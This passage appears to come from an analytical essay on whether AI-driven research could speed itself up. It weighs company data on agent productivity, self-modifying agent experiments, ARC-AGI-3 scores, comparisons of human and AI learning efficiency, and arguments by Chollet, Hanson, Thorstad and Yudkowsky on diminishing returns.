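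A steep fall in returns also means that an AI company's spending on agents can understate their importance. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that an agent can usually do a task more cheaply than a person or can't do it at all. A company then gets a lot of value from its first dollars and has little reason to spend more. When it spends the optimal amount, the ratio of cost to value equals the elasticity of value with respect to spending. With an elasticity of 0.1, for example, an agent that costs $1 million produces $10 million in value.

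### What AI companies report

AI companies can observe agents at work on real research, though not under controlled conditions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how the company's researchers use agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without help rose.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
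|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The odds of success rose nearly threefold for the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold for the longer ones. But the mix of tasks also changed, and researchers may simply have learned which tasks to delegate. Both rows give success rates at two dates, so they don't measure how success rises with spending on a given task.

Success rates also differ widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed on 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). If research needs both skills, the weaker one limits how much the stronger one can speed up the research.

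Use of agents has grown much faster than their success. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August. By October the figure was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI, and agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days for each researcher's day. These figures measure effort, so they can rise without any improvement in results. OpenAI reported that researchers were running more experiments than ever, but it also had much more computing power than before. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents wrote, and a person had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the first half of the year.

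*When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, describes a test that the company gives each new model. Claude gets the code for training a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

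Different starting points explain much of the gap between the 52-fold gain on Anthropic's test and the 1.5 percent gain on NanoGPT. Contributors had already spent two years removing waste from the NanoGPT program, while Anthropic's test begins with code that has a lot of room for improvement. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on that room and doesn't translate into faster training of real models. The test shows how quickly AI systems' ability has risen, but the NanoGPT result is a better guide to the return to research on an AI company's programs, which are already well optimised.

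### Reported and measured speed-ups

Estimates of how much agents speed up their users vary widely. The fourfold gain reported at Anthropic was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, and the company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. At OpenAI, the median respondent in a survey of 101 people said they would give up 40 percent of their team for three months of access to the best agents. If output is proportional to headcount, this implies a speed-up of about 1.7 times, because 60 percent of the team with agents would match the full team without them.

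People are poor judges of how much AI tools speed up their work. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the trial is weak evidence of the size of today's speed-up, but it is still a good reason not to rely on surveys to measure it.

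The trial has become harder to repeat. METR (2026) found that many programmers now run agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measures their productivity.

Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa argues that standard economic assumptions still imply a more than twofold speed-up for individual researchers. A simple model shows how eight times as much code could produce a much smaller gain in output. Suppose that researchers still spend a third of their time writing code, as they did before, and that output is a geometric average of code and all other work, weighted by time spent. Eight times as much code then raises output by a factor of 8^(1/3), or 2. If coding took half of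 their time, output would rise by a factor of 2.8.

The gain for a whole company can be smaller still, because work that AI hasn't sped up becomes the bottleneck. If AI does half of a project's work four times as fast and the other half goes at the old speed, the whole project goes only 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic has had this problem in code review, where people couldn't keep up with the code Claude produced.

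The best measurement, based on results instead of activity, comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic's progress. The Rundown AI reports that, on clearly defined tasks, the company's benchmark scores were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. However, this was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's earlier review of Anthropic's own report on the risks of automated research had a similar problem, because that report relied substantially on evidence that isn't public.

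The feedback loop depends on the return, meaning how much each further improvement in AI adds. These speed-ups don't measure that, because a fourfold gain from AI could come from one large jump or many small ones. Cunningham and colleagues therefore state their threshold as a rise of about 15 percent in research productivity per ECI point.

### Finding ideas and judging them

Much of the work in these tests has a clear goal. Researchers also choose which ideas to pursue, and agents may be worse at that.

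In one project at Anthropic, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Without any new method, the strong model performs only as well as its weak supervisor, but it performs much better when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between these two levels of performance in about a week, whereas the agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

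The agents clearly won on this problem, but the result compares only one human budget with one much larger agent budget, so it can't show which side would have gained more from a second week. At $150 an hour, the two people's labour would have cost about $12,000 if each worked 40 hours.

On this problem, the agents could score each method they tried and keep what worked. Judging an idea before trying it means deciding without a score. Anthropic tested this kind of judgement on small decisions. Favaro and Clark took 129 moments from real research sessions when a person had chosen a poor direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the two choices. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion beat the person's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's did so 64 percent of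 the time in April 2026.

These moments favour the model because the researchers picked ones where the person had made a mistake. In another 127 moments, where the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. If a session contained equal numbers of both kinds, a model that won 64 percent of the first kind and 20 percent of the second would win 42 percent overall. It would be useful as an adviser, since the person could ignore its worse suggestions, but it would steer less well on its own than the person would.

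Anthropic argues that agents' weak judgement may matter less than it seems, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents could speed up progress a lot without good judgement. But researchers with worse judgement waste more experiments, and experiments use scarce computing power. One NanoGPT contributor spent about 20 hours on dead ends around a single record, and an agent with worse judgement and a much larger budget could waste far more.

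### Agents that rewrite their own code

A few experiments let an agent edit the program that controls it. This program, often called a scaffold, determines which tools the language model can use, how it checks its work and when it tries again.

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, starts with a simple coding agent. In each round, the system picks an agent from its collection, has that agent propose and write a change to its own code, and tests the new version on programming problems. Versions that still work join the collection, including some that score worse than their parents, because a poor version sometimes leads to a better one. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the best score rose from 14 to 31 percent.

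On SWE-bench that is an average gain of about 0.4 percentage points per round. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent, rather than its improved successors, made all the changes, and this version made less progress. This is rare direct evidence that being better at a task made an AI system better at improving itself.

The language model inside the agent stayed the same throughout, which limits how far such a loop can go. A better scaffold can help a model use more of its ability, for example by making it test several solutions, but no scaffold will let it fix a fault it can't diagnose. Under Cunningham and Shetty's model, we would expect fast gains that level off at the limit of the language model's ability. Gains from a scaffold also don't make the next language model cheaper to train, so they are a small part of the loop that the research equation describes.

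The model's programming ability matters from the beginning. In *Self-Taught Optimizer* (2023), Zelikman and colleagues asked a language model to improve a short program that improves other programs. The program got better over a few rounds with GPT-4 but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5.

Another approach is to train a model on its own best answers, then repeat the process with the new model. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, a forum post from the early 2020s, proposed measuring the gain from each round as one of the simplest tests of self-improvement. Its writer knew of no such measurements and guessed, with 65 percent confidence, that returns would generally diminish.

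### From one generation to the next

Progress can speed up without feedback getting stronger. If agents doubled research effort in 2026 but never improved after that, progress would speed up once, then slow down as ideas became harder to find. The 1.9x speed-up at Anthropic is consistent with both a one-time boost like this and feedback that keeps getting stronger.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the two cases with a number like the one that epidemiologists use for infections:

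R_AI = χ · a / σ

In the formula R_AI = aχ/σ, a is how much a small gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing, review and training, and σ (sigma) is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. Suppose a gain could make research 12 percent more productive, half of this benefit remains, and further progress becomes 8 percent harder. R_AI is then 0.12 × 0.5 / 0.08, or 0.75. When research is fast compared with the time it takes to build a new model, an extra improvement shrinks to about three quarters of its size with each development cycle. If all of the benefit remained, R_AI would be 1.5 and the improvement would grow by half each cycle.

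More money or computing power can speed up progress without changing R_AI. R_AI can also pass 1 well before anyone notices an acceleration, because the effect is small at first and takes a full development cycle to feed back. Burtsev therefore argues that analysts need to compare feedback across successive cycles instead of looking at how steeply benchmark scores rise.

Companies can also push one another over the threshold. For example, each improvement at either of two companies might lead to 0.7 further improvements at that company and 0.4 at the other. Neither company's loop could sustain itself alone, but together they would have an R_AI of 1.1. An assessment of only one company could miss this.

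The available data mostly track capability, not feedback. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven. The three models it gives as examples don't show this acceleration by themselves. Task length rose from four minutes to 90 in the first year, about four and a half doublings, and from 90 minutes to 12 hours in the second, three doublings. A trend based on many models is better evidence than these three, but the difference shows how easily the choice of models can change the result.

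Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. It found none on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Because WeirdML is closer to AI research than most mathematics, this is weak evidence that the acceleration is narrower than the other three measures suggest.

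Researchers lack a measure of how much of each new model's improvement came from AI systems' own research. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the share of their technical advances that AI produces and how fast their internal algorithmic efficiency is growing. With both figures for several consecutive generations of models, analysts could see whether AI's contribution was growing faster than the difficulty of the research.

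Forecasters have to fill this gap with assumptions. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, AI systems speed up a leading company's research more and more, and superintelligence arrives before the end of 2027.

That date depends on how fast the speed-up grows as models improve, and the published data don't show that growth across several generations of models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers no, based on early results from InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test. The scenario could still prove roughly right, because agents improved very quickly at well-defined research tasks during 2026.

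## How much people and AI systems learn from the same experience

Learning efficiency is the skill a learner gains per unit of experience or computation, such as an example, a move in a game or an operation on a chip. It differs from the return to research, which is how quickly work on a learning method improves it. Suppose one training method needs 1,000 examples of a task and another needs ten. If a year of research halves the first number and the same amount of work leaves the second unchanged, research on the less efficient method has the higher return. A large gap in learning efficiency between people and AI systems is therefore compatible with high returns to AI research, and may even mean that researchers still have many improvements to find.

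In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as learning efficiency. He argued that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data or build it in by hand. By his definition, a person who plays chess well after a thousand games is more intelligent than a program that needs a billion games to play equally well. The definition also takes account of what the learner knew at the start and how far the new tasks differ from the ones it practised.

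### Language from millions or trillions of words

The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, which adds up to 24 to 84 million by age 12. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words. That is between 300,000 and 1.1 million times as many words as a child hears by age 12.

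This ratio overstates the difference in efficiency, because the two learners don't end up with the same skills. Qwen3's text covers more than a hundred languages, along with law, chemistry and programming. A fair comparison would measure how much text each learner needs to reach the same level in the same skill. The BabyLM competition comes closer by limiting entrants to 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder category.

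The gap in grammar then becomes much smaller. In the first competition, in 2023, the winning models outscored some models trained on trillions of words. The organisers' tests mostly cover grammar and simple comprehension. The 2024 winner combined two standard training exercises, predicting the next word and filling in missing words. Attempts to imitate childhood more directly did less well. Presenting easy text before hard text brought little benefit in 2023, and in 2024 no entry that learned from both pictures and text beat the organisers' baseline models.

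The 2024 organisers also found that entries that used more computation generally scored higher. Some leading models had trained on the same text hundreds of times, so in 2025 the organisers capped training at ten passes. More computation can evidently make up for scarce data, at least in learning grammar. But a 12-year-old can also argue, do arithmetic and explain a joke, and BabyLM's results don't show that a model could learn to do these things from the same number of words.

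People may be making the same trade. A common estimate, discussed below, is that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, or about 10^24 over 30 years. Meta used about 38 times as many operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, but about 56,000 times as many words as a person hears in 30 years at the top of BabyLM's range. Most of the brain's activity has nothing to do with language, and the model and the person have different abilities. Still, people seem to have a far larger advantage in data than in computation.

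One objection is that a child starts with better priors, in Chollet's terms, because evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. Counting only the words a child encounters therefore leaves out most of what prepared the child to learn.

One reply is that a genome is too small to hold much knowledge. Forethought puts the genome's capacity at about a billion bits, while Qwen3's training text is more than a million times as large. Evolution also could not have prepared children specifically for English or long division, since both are recent inventions. But it could have passed on a good way of learning and some helpful starting assumptions, such as that objects persist.

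This reply answers only part of the objection. A billion bits is more than enough to encode an excellent learning method, and evolution may have needed an enormous search to find it. In the research equation, that search counts as research effort, not as the learner's experience. The child therefore shows that very data-efficient learning is possible, but not that a method for it is easy to find.

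### Learning unfamiliar games

It is hard to compare how models and children learn language because they learn from such different material. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which people and AI systems get the same experience. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built 135 small computer games that come with no instructions. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press one of a few keys or click on a cell. Players have to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

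The test counts actions. Thinking is free, so a system can reason for an hour before each move without losing points. For each level, the score is

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

with the ratio capped at 1.15. An AI that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more, and levels that the system fails to complete count as zero.

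To set the human baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game for the first time. It kept only the games that at least two of them finished, so its claim that people can solve every game doesn't mean a typical player can. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. Leaving out those who gave up makes the baseline harder to beat.

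When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 percent. According to ARC Prize's *Results* table, GPT-5.6 reached 7.8 percent on 9 July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent two weeks later, and GPT-6 Astra reached nearly 100 percent in early September.

Part of the jump came from a change in the harness, the program that connects a model to the game. In the foundation's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. A provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's score with an adapter, 99.9 percent, to GPT-5.6's score without one, 7.8 percent. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, still eight times GPT-5.6's score.

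*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives standard scores for the newest models from the foundation's December results. The OpenAI and Google models' higher scores in the table come from adapters.

| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
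| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra with an adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading system works out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

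*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous competition, treats action efficiency and learning efficiency as the same thing. They are close, but counting actions leaves out computation. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost about $18,800, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that part of the test. The foundation paid its human players about $13 per game, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra learned more from each move than people did, but at perhaps 20 times the price per game.

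The count also leaves out what the player knew beforehand. Astra had been trained on a large part of what people have written, including a great deal about games and puzzles, and a developer can train a model on thousands of invented games in the same style. The foundation guards against memorisation by keeping 110 of the 135 games private and making them different from the public ones. In its paper, the foundation says it suspects that developers' models had learned the format of its earlier tests, since one model used the tests' colour codes although nobody had mentioned them. By Chollet's definition, a system should get less credit for a high score after such preparation, but nobody knows how much less.

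The early scores, by contrast, seem to have understated how well AI systems learn rules. *DiG-bench* (2026), which introduces a test of discovery in text games, also describes a side experiment with text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, although it had scored only 0.4 percent on the original test, and people showed no advantage in number of steps. The experiment covered only five games, and the text versions could not copy the spatial puzzles exactly, but the result suggests that much of the gap in March came from trouble seeing the grid rather than learning the rules.

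The games are much simpler than research. Their rules are fixed, each has a definite goal, and most people who finish one do so in minutes. Astra's result is strong evidence that an AI system can learn a small, self-contained world from less experience than a person needs, but weak evidence about how much an AI system learns from a month of failed experiments.

### Whether the learning lasts

A person who works on a project for a month knows more about it at the end than at the beginning. Most AI agents run on a model whose weights, the numbers adjusted during training, stay fixed while the agent works. These agents can learn during a task by keeping information in their context, the text the model can take into account at once, or by writing files to read later.

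Keeping that information matters a great deal. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a gain from letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning between moves and condense its history instead of losing the oldest part. With an adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent, compared with 62.7 percent at maximum effort in the standard harness, so remembering what it had worked out helped Astra more than thinking harder each time.

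An AI agent can also keep what it learns in files. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions, then records which rules it has confirmed, which it has ruled out and which scripts it can reuse. The files remain available when the agent's context fills up and it has to start a new one. A version of this system that used a much smaller open model on a single graphics chip scored 75.6 percent on the public leaderboard of the 2026 contest, without training any weights on the test games.

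These gains last for the length of a game. It is less clear whether they build up over longer periods, because notes can also get worse. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Qizheng Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrote its notes after each task in a set of simulated phone apps. When the notes were about 18,000 tokens long, the agent succeeded 67 percent of the time. In the next rewrite it cut them to 122 tokens, and its success rate fell to 57 percent, below the 64 percent it achieved without notes. The researchers avoided such collapses by having the agent add and edit small separate entries instead of rewriting everything.

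The alternative is to change the model's weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model read a passage, write its own study notes and train on them. It later answered 47 percent of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it, compared with 33.5 percent after training on the passage alone. But as the model studied one passage after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. Researchers have known about this problem in neural networks since the 1980s and call it catastrophic forgetting. People and firms forget too, as Lockheed did when it laid off its workers, but learning a new fact doesn't usually make a person forget an old one.

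Agents have an advantage over people because a company can collect the records of a million agents' work and train its next model on the useful parts, so that every copy benefits. This learning lasts, but it arrives months later, and a developer has to choose what is worth keeping. The delay could matter for AI research. Human contributors to the NanoGPT contest improved their intuitions as they worked, whereas an agent that starts each project with the same intuitions has to rely on its notes.

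### Four orders of magnitude

Forecasters use the gap between human and AI learning to estimate how much AI training could improve before it reaches its limits. In the Forethought study that put the return to AI research at about 1.2, Davidson and Houlden estimate that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matches human learning.

The calculation assumes that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second and that lifetime learning lasts 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, for a total of 10^24 operations. It also assumes that a developer trains the first AI able to do all AI research with 10^28 operations, which is 10,000 times the human total.

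The comparison works only if the two learners end up equally capable. Davidson and Houlden therefore assume that, once trained, the AI does AI research as well as a human expert using the same amount of computation. The AI would still be 10,000 times less efficient than a person at acquiring that skill.

Both numbers are uncertain. In a 2020 review for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Joseph Carlsmith considered anything from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second plausible for the brain, so the gap could be two orders of magnitude larger or smaller. The AI figure is a guess about a system that doesn't exist yet. If developers automated AI research with 10^26 operations, the gap would be a hundredfold. Davidson and Houlden estimate the gap at two to six orders of magnitude.

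They don't treat human learning as the limit, and list several ways in which a learner could do better than a person.

| Possible gain beyond human learning | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Spending all of training on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better-organised material and superhuman demonstrations | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
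| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Sharing information directly instead of through language | 3 to 10 |

The physical constraints include slow signals between distant parts of the brain and connections that each adjust only to what happens nearby. Standard AI training adjusts every connection in a network according to its effect on the final result. Davidson and Houlden also argue that the brain is "undertrained", meaning it is very large for the amount of experience it gets.

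The gains they list add up to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude, but they lower the top of the range to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap below human level gives room for 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, which they translate into 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace of about tenfold a year.

Humans show that human-level learning efficiency is possible, but there is no such example for gains beyond it. The factors in the table are mostly judgements, and multiplying six of them compounds any optimism they share. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the total would be far larger than any recorded gain in training efficiency, and call this difference a "massive remaining uncertainty".

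### Room to improve and speed of improvement

How fast AI systems could use the room for improvement depends on the return to research, so we could not infer it even from an exact figure for that room. With λ = 1 and a constant r, a 10,000-fold gain requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 10,000^(1/r).

| Return to research | Growth in cumulative effort needed for a 10,000-fold gain |
|---|---|
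| 0.32 (Wright's aircraft) | 3 trillion-fold |
| 0.5 | 100 million-fold |
| 1 | 10,000-fold |
| 1.2 | about 2,200-fold |
| 2 | 100-fold |

The gap between AI and human learning would be practically impossible to close at Wright's exponent, but a project whose AI systems did most of the work could close it if the return were 2.

More room for improvement would let progress accelerate for longer, because returns probably get worse as a technology nears its limits. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 after a sixth of the distance, measured in orders of magnitude. With 11 orders of magnitude to go, the middle of their range, progress would accelerate for about 1.8 of them, a nearly 70-fold gain in efficiency, and then slow down. If the limit were exactly at the human level,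 four orders of magnitude away, acceleration would end after a gain of less than fivefold. Even with a distant limit, progress wouldn't start to accelerate if r were below 1.

The straight line is a guess. Davidson and Houlden note that returns could worsen much earlier, for example if large gains require enormous experiments, or only once efficiency is within a factor of ten of the limit.

### Whether AI can follow the same route

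If the estimate of the brain's computing power is right, the brain can learn what an expert knows with roughly 10^24 operations, but software on today's chips may not be able to. Evolution developed the brain's structure and its way of learning together, whereas an AI project with a fixed stock of chips can change only the software. Moving data in and out of memory is slow on a chip compared with doing arithmetic, while the brain stores information in the same connections that process it. A method that needs constant small changes to trillions of connections might therefore work well in the brain but run badly on a chip.

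AI doesn't have to copy the brain to match its efficiency. AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any person by a method no person could use, though it played millions of games to do so. More recently, the leading systems have come to need fewer actions than people to learn the games in ARC-AGI-3. Unlike children, they became quick learners through vast amounts of earlier training. This approach uses more computation to reduce the experience needed, so it doesn't close a gap in computation.

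This gap also differs from the algorithmic efficiency in the research equation, which tracks falls in the compute needed for a fixed capability. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the distance to the limit concerns how much more capability developers could get from a fixed amount of compute. They think reductions in the compute needed for a fixed capability could run out much sooner, because no method could train a human-level system with the compute that GPT-4 uses to produce a single word. A project could therefore have many orders of magnitude of gains left in building better systems, but far fewer in reducing the compute needed to match its present one.

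## Whether human learning is the right comparison

An argument by analogy starts from two things that are alike in some respects and concludes that they are alike in another. Its strength depends on how the respects are connected. Two cars of the same model probably use similar amounts of fuel, because they have the same engine, but two cars of the same colour may not. Applied to self-improvement, the argument runs as follows:

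- People who work at improving themselves meet diminishing returns.
- The cause lies in improvement itself and not in human brains.
- AI self-improvement shares that cause.
- Therefore AI self-improvement will meet diminishing returns too.

The premise that people get diminishing returns from learning is mostly true. Exceptions include the NanoGPT contestants, whose effort per percentage gain held steady while they halved the training time, and learners who start improving again after finding a new method. But for practice at a fixed task, diminishing returns are about as well supported as anything in the study of skill.

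To show that AI progress will slow down, the analogy with human learning has to establish how steeply the returns to AI self-improvement will diminish, not just that they will. Chip density had diminishing returns for decades, but its return to research was still about 5, far above the threshold for acceleration.

### The case from Hanson and Chollet

The economist Robin Hanson thinks "intelligence", like "betterness", is a label for a great many useful capacities. Making something broadly smarter means improving many of them, and he sees no quick way to do that except by removing an artificial limit, as when a drug that dulls someone's mind wears off. In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he parodies the idea of rapid self-improvement by imagining someone who discovers a general theory of betterness. This person uses it to become healthier, richer and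 better organised, then to improve the theory itself, and soon rules the world. The story is silly because we have no reason to expect such a theory.

Language models are a problem for this argument. More training compute or a better training method raises a model's scores on many unrelated tests, even though the earlier models weren't impaired the way a drugged person is. General improvements to AI therefore seem more common than Hanson suggested. His skepticism is also mainly about one system suddenly taking over the world, rather than AI progress as a whole. He doesn't call such a takeover impossible, but he wants clearer signs that a general theory of intelligence exists before taking the fear seriously. He accepts that the world's growth rate might rise, as it has before.

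Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, argues from the history of science that exponentially growing resources produce only linear progress. Science already improves itself, since discoveries give later researchers better tools and ideas, and the number of scientists grew roughly tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Yet Chollet judges that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before.

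He supports this with a simulation of a field that contains 100 possible discoveries. Each discovery has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another with 100 points of effort each, and each takes the set of discoveries that has the most total impact within that limit. Over 100 runs, the first researcher's impact averaged 801, the second's 310 and the third's 246.

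The decline that Chollet calls exponential fits a square-root law much better. If each researcher's impact fell by the same factor, the third researcher's impact would be only about 120, which is too low. If researchers take the discoveries with the most impact per unit of effort first, total impact in this set-up grows as the square root of total effort, which predicts about 816, 338 and 260 for the first three researchers. The law holds until about 17 researchers have collected two thirds of the available impact. Until then, exponentially growing resources would produce exponential progress at half the growth rate, rather than linear progress.

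The simulation gives more support to Chollet's view of AI, but that support depends on assuming that the gains from discoveries add. If they did, impact could stand for efficiency, the learning exponent b would be 0.5, and an AI that did its own research would improve linearly. Improvements to a training program multiply, so one that cuts training time by 10 percent and another that cuts it by 20 percent together cut it by 28 percent. If impact instead measures the logarithm of efficiency, the same square-root law gives a b that rises as discoveries accumulate. It passes 1 once efficiency has grown about 7.4-fold, provided that the field still has enough left to discover. The simulation therefore can't settle whether Chollet is right about AI without evidence about how discoveries combine.

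Chollet also models an AI that rewrites its own code. Every discovery speeds up the search for the next, but each is worth only a constant fraction of the last. If that fraction is 0.8, all the discoveries together can never be worth more than five times the first. The AI's speed approaches a ceiling while its discoveries keep shrinking, so progress fades toward zero. Chollet allows that progress could look exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make. The ceiling is an assumption of the model, and its height determines whether progress fades after a modest gain or a gain of ten orders of magnitude.

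Companies can be self-improving systems too. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding discusses an example from the writer Ramez Naam, who pointed out that Intel uses computers running on its old chips to help design new ones. This never led to runaway improvement, but Intel, like the rest of chip research, relied on human engineers, so better chips did not improve most of the process that produced them.

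### Where the diminishing returns come from

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the best defence of the claim that diminishing returns have nothing to do with brains. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first, whoever holds the rod, so the growing difficulty is "a feature of problems, not agents". Drug research is one of his examples. A billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, paid for more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and for less than one in the 2000s. (Stricter safety rules probably account for part of that fall.)

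The main theories of practice are based on the same idea, but people also slow down for reasons that come from being human. Thorstad grants one such reason, that researchers have to master a growing stock of knowledge before they can add to it.

| Why people's gains shrink | Where the cause lies | Would an AI system share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods become scarcer | The task | Yes |
| Larger patterns recur less often | The task | Yes |
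| Experiments take time and equipment | The outside world | Yes |
| Newcomers need ever longer training to reach the frontier | Brains and lifespans | Mostly no |
| Skills have less time to pay off as retirement nears | Lifespans | No |
| Seeing a signal and moving a hand take a minimum time | The body | No, though chips have limits of their own |

The human curves mix these causes, and how much each contributes matters a great deal near the threshold. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy imply that β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, is about 3. If two thirds of this came from the growing burden of knowledge and AI systems escaped that burden, they would face a β of 1, and with λ = 1 their return to research would be 1. If the burden accounted for only a tenth, the return would be 0.37.

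Thorstad is therefore right that AI research will meet diminishing returns, and the estimates from algorithmic progress support this. He also argues that even slowly diminishing returns, compounded over many rounds of self-improvement, would severely limit growth. That argument fails if each round supplies more research effort than the next one requires. He cites the 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research as evidence against an explosion, but the same data imply a return of about 5.

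### The brain that does the improving

Yudkowsky's main objection to the comparison is that people improve their skills and tools while their brains stay roughly the same. He argues that the inventors of farming, science and computers could not use what they gained to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. An AI project could use its gains to make the equivalent of all three improvements.

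To illustrate the difference, he recalls asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected computing power to keep doubling on schedule even after machines had far surpassed people, why the schedule would stay the same if the machines were doing the research. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the engineers ran on those computers, the next doubling would take 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months.

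Yudkowsky accepts the direction of the 36-month calculation but not the figure. The chip data allow a slightly better calculation. With a return of 5, each doubling would take 57 percent as long as the last instead of half as long, and the total would be 42 months instead of 36. Diminishing returns this mild make little difference. Both calculations leave out the time it takes to build a chip factory, which matters far more.

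MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), also by Yudkowsky, answers a later essay in which Chollet extended his argument from science to civilisation. Chollet held that civilisation has long been improving itself at a roughly linear pace, and that smarter machines would simply become part of that process. Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has grown exponentially, so feedback among people does not always slow to linear progress. He also denies that one slow feedback loop tells us much about another, since neutrons in a bomb and savings in a bank both multiply, but at very different speeds.

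He also does not accept that human geniuses mark the limit of what intelligence can do. No person could have worked out Go strategy alone and then beaten the world's best players, but AlphaGo Zero did so in three days.

Yudkowsky largely agrees with Chollet, however, that recent scientific progress looks linear. He blames human bureaucracies and expects that a single unified agent would do better, but he offers little evidence for this. The effort needed for each doubling of chip density has risen steadily, even though the industry has strong incentives to avoid waste, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the problems themselves.

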